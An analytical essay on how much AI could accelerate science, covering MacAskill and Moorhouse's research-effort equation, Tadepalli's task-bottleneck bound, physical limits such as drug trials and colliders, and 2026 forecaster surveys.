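To speed up science, an AI that surpasses the best individual scientist still has to add something to what whole scientific communities can do. Peter Higgs and others proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists at CERN didn't find it until 2012. No theorist could have confirmed it in the 1960s by thinking harder, because confirmation required a huge collider and thousands of people to build and run it.

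Large communities can also waste much of their members' ability. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against tens of thousands of people, who discussed each move online and voted on it with advice from four strong young players. Kasparov won, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently. But nobody can divide the choice of a chess move into thousands of separate jobs, as CERN's physicists could with the design of a detector, so the game is better evidence about decisions that need one coherent plan, such as what a laboratory should work on next.

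In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons between AI and people working without it, because people can use AI as a tool. They say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. That is true only as long as the people add something. Strong chess players working with computers could once beat computers alone, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little.

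### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI would make science much faster, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they use an equation from economics to estimate by how much:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is total research effort, and c is a constant. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two kinds of diminishing returns. λ accounts for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast (100^0.75). β accounts for "fishing out", in which people find the easy ideas first, leaving the harder ones. The larger β is, the more effort each further improvement takes.

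The estimate of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found that the effective number of researchers had grown about 20-fold since 1930, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. On average, each researcher now contributes about a twentieth as much to the rate of progress as in 1930. The burden of knowledge may be one reason. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip also came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

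Chollet had similarly thought that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, despite far greater resources. He concluded that science doesn't accelerate even when it improves its own tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that each advance takes more effort than the last, but they expect AI to supply that effort far faster than population growth and education did.

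Their calculation starts from the past century, when research effort grew by about 4% a year. Technology can improve at a steady rate only if effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. In the equation, that steady rate is

λ × 4% / β = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then become harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort also has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. After ten years, it is

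21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

times its original level. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore say that a century's progress in a decade requires at least 600 times the research effort. The sudden jump at the start is unrealistic. If effort grew at a constant rate instead, it would have to double every year, which makes it about 1,000 times as large after ten years.

The requirement depends on how much work AI systems would duplicate. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication among people to a decline in researchers' average ability, which wouldn't affect copies of an AI. With no duplication, the requirement would be about 290-fold.

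MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more effort than this. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches total human effort, it grows about fivefold a year, or 10-million-fold in a decade. The equation then gives more than 300 years' worth of progress in ten years.

However, A measures technology by its effect on productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given labour and equipment. If productivity grows by 1.25% a year, it will be about 3.5 times as high after a century. A better way of organising warehouses would raise A, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not. The equation is therefore only a rough guide to the pace of science.

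### Thought without experiments

The equation accounts only for the thinking in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also takes laboratories, materials and waiting, but they offer several reasons why these wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade. Progress in technology is an average across fields, so rapid advances in computer science could make up for slow ones in particle physics. AI systems could reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They could also put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots.

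Greater research ability should lead to better use of each experiment. For example, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could raise the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although each drug would take as long to test as before.

To allow for physical constraints, MacAskill and Moorhouse divide research effort into cognitive labour C and physical resources P:

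S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

They base the 0.7 on the share of research spending that goes to labour. If P doesn't grow, their figures imply that cognitive labour would have to grow about 7,000-fold to produce a century's progress in a decade. In their main argument they allow for 10,000-fold growth, which is still far less than they expect AI to provide.

This formula is weak because it assumes more thought can always make up for a lack of equipment. Doubling C raises S by 62% (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62) however scarce equipment is. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, a 10-million-fold increase in effort makes technology improve only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that the case for a century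 of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under those assumptions.

### The bottleneck bound

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to another feature of the standard equation, which is that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. It implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Those tasks limit the whole, however much AI labour is available for the rest:

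maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the research capacity of human researchers working without AI. α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, so 1 − α is the share that still needs people. The substitution parameter σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. If σ is 0, extra work on some tasks can't make up for a shortage on others at all, just as extra wheels don't help a car factory that has run out of engines. As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears.

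Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5. The exponent 1/(1 − σ) is then 2, and the maximum is L / 0.1² = 100L. Even unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity at most 100-fold.

When σ is 0.5, the formula works like adding up the time each stage of a project takes. If a project has ten equal stages and AI finishes nine of them instantly, only a tenth of the work is left. The people who would have worked on the other nine can move to the last stage, which then has ten times its usual staff and takes a tenth of its usual time. The whole project therefore takes a hundredth as long.

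If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the same reasoning gives a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. The last few tasks matter so much because each task AI takes over frees people to work on the rest.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if σ = 0 | Maximum if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

These are upper limits, which research would not reach if AI labour were limited. If 90% of tasks were automated, σ were 0.5, and AI labour equalled 100 times the human workforce, research capacity would rise about 55-fold.

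Even a 100-fold ceiling on research effort would allow very rapid progress. If research effort suddenly rose 100-fold and stayed there for ten years, MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation would give nearly 80 years' worth of progress, and a tenfold rise would give about 33. A bottleneck would therefore have to be quite severe to keep science near its present pace.

Physical experiments can slow a project more than Tadepalli's formula implies, because extra people can't always speed them up. If the last stage of the project is waiting for cells to grow, ten times the staff won't shorten it, and the project takes a tenth as long instead of a hundredth. The formula also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

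AI may not stay at 90% of tasks for long. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that still needed people. On the software and research tasks that METR uses, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At this rate, AI would go from 90% of tasks to 99% in about eleven months. But the estimate assumes that only length makes a task hard. Choosing a good research question may take a person one afternoon, and AI has done worse at open-ended judgement than at much longer programming tasks. Genewein and colleagues point out that there would be increasing pressure to automate the tasks that still need people, which could leave fewer of them but wouldn't make judgement easier to train.

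Tadepalli also asked whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computers or people. This would require AI to take over tasks fast enough, and its running costs to fall fast enough to supply the labour. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain figures at random from plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The condition on running costs failed more often, because doubling cumulative research made AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two that each round must gain to sustain the next.

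### Fields that need thought, computation or trials

Mathematics depends almost entirely on thought, and it has sped up the most, with well-known open problems being solved at nearly seventy times the earlier rate. Machine learning research also needs computing power for experiments, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that it sped up only about 1.7-fold. A count of solved problems isn't directly comparable with an estimate of overall progress, but both speed-ups came from the same generation of models. Some of the difference is probably due to the need for experiments, and some to AI's weaker performance when no proof checker can verify the work.

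Biology includes both fast and slow research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold predicted as many protein structures in one year as laboratories would have worked out in 80. Yet US regulators approved 53 new drugs in 2020, the year of AlphaFold's success, and 50 in 2024. Drugs usually take about a decade to develop, so it is too soon to say that AlphaFold had no effect. But making one step 80 times faster clearly hasn't made the whole process anywhere near 80 times faster.

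Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so even a perfect vaccine designer would have saved less than a week. Almost all the remaining time before the vaccine's approval in December went on testing and manufacturing. Some of the delay to the first vaccines was administrative. Outside advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and US rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

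In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise both common responses to this problem, which are to assume that superintelligent AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases, or to point to clinical trials and end the discussion there. They ask whether trials could be made faster, for example by simulating a drug's effects on computers or reforming the agencies that regulate testing. A society that made such changes could get much more benefit from the same AI.

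Particle physics and ecology have less room for this kind of reform. Nobody can shorten a bird's breeding season, and a new collider takes many years to build even after physicists agree on the design. AI could still help physicists get more out of existing data or design a cheaper collider.

### What forecasters expect

Some arguments that science would continue at about its present pace would still apply even if an AI were better than any person at every mental part of research. Chollet's is one, because it doesn't depend on how good a mind could be. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would also still apply. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society because people have to turn new methods into products, decide to use them and reorganise their work. Their claim about forecasting elections is different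 because it concerns how much better than people any mind could be.

Most published forecasts are about ability. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, said 2047.

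Anthropic's surveys suggest much earlier dates, but for a much easier milestone. *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, reported that 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Both groups were polled in August and largely agreed about what AI could already do. Someone could consistently expect AI to be capable of one such discovery by 2030 and to outperform most professionals in every desk job around 2050. The panel also answered before most of the year's mathematical results, and Anthropic's staff have a stake in the company's success.

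Neither survey asked how fast science would become. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse judged it more likely than not that a century's progress would happen in a decade. That decade would begin soon after AI matches human research effort, possibly with a delay of a few years. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they too expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly on points other than capabilities, because they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society.

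They also disagree somewhat about ability. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, people will still have to do the open-ended tasks, α will stay well below 1, and science will have a bottleneck even in fields that need no laboratory. Better models could close the gap, but they couldn't by themselves change the law on drug trials or decide how many colliders governments will pay for. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast also depends on countries not collectively agreeing to slow AI down.
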